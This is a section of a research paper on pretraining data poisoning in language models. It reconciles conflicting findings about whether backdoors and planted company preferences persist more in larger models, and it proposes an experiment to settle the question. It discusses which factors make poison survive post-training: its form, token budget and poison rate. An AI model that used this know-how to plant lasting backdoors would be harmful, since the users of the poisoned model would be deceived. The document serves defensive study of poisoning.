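### Why the results on model size differ

Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept a smaller share of the poison's effect after fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues found that attacks on larger models had a higher final success rate. Both findings can be true, because a large model could learn more from the poison, lose a bigger share of it and still finish with a stronger effect than a small model.

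In the agent experiment, the everyday backdoor kept 92% to 101% of its average score between supervised fine-tuning and the finished agent, at every model size. The size trend was therefore already present after supervised fine-tuning, the same stage at which the preference had faded in larger models. The share retained through all of post-training can't be calculated, because the scores after pretraining don't show what the models had learned.

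The models in the two experiments also overlap little in size. Only two of the models with the planted preference, those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, are at least as large as the smallest agent. The remaining preference was slightly stronger in the larger of these two at all three poison rates with the main layout of the poison, and slightly weaker with the two other layouts. The experiments therefore don't clearly conflict in the range of sizes that both cover.

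Several other differences could produce opposite trends:

- **Behaviour.** Clean text can contradict a preference between two companies more directly than it can a backdoor with a rare trigger.
- **Form of the poison.** Graf and colleagues drew on 40 short texts in each experiment, which the models must have met many times. The poison for the agents was far more varied. In the agent experiment, changing only the form and content of the poison moved the final score from 3.2% to 92.7%.
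- **Score.** A comparison of probabilities can detect a slight preference that would rarely change a written answer. Counting one success in 32 attempts detects rare events but ignores changes in probability too small to produce any.
- **Token budget.** In the main agent experiment, every model trained on the same 100 million poison tokens. In the preference experiment, the poison and the clean text both grew twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest.
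- **Post-training.** Chat training may teach a model to compare companies more evenly. Training on command-line tasks makes an agent better at producing commands, and the attacker's behaviour is itself a command.

Earlier work doesn't settle whether poison persists more in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues found that it did, but they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining and found a clear size trend for only one of four attacks. They also trained models of every size on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest model had about 12 times as much text per parameter as the largest.

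### An experiment that would decide it

A shared experiment would plant both behaviours in one family of models, from 65 million to at least 4 billion parameters. One series would keep the number of poison tokens fixed as the models grow, and another would keep the percentage of poison in the training data fixed. The poison would take the same forms for both behaviours, and every model would go through both post-training recipes.

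After each stage, the testers would measure the probability of the attacker's output and how often the model produces it in one attempt and within 32 attempts. They would need clean baselines at every size, the same prompts without the trigger, and enough seeds to account for differences as large as those in the agent experiment. If the preference faded with size while the backdoor grew stronger under identical conditions, the type of behaviour would explain the difference. If both grew stronger with size under one post-training recipe and both faded under the other, the recipe would explain it.

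Testers could do part of this with little computing time by reusing existing models. Pretraining each agent took two to five days on 8 or 16 graphics processors, but supervised fine-tuning took less than eight hours. Each group could put its poisoned pretrained models through the other group's post-training and see whether the size trend changed.

None of this work would be at the scale of the largest commercial models, which only their developers can pretrain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these developers deliberately plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and measure which ones remain at the end. The developers would know each backdoor's poison rate, trigger and intended behaviour, and could test for it after every stage of training.
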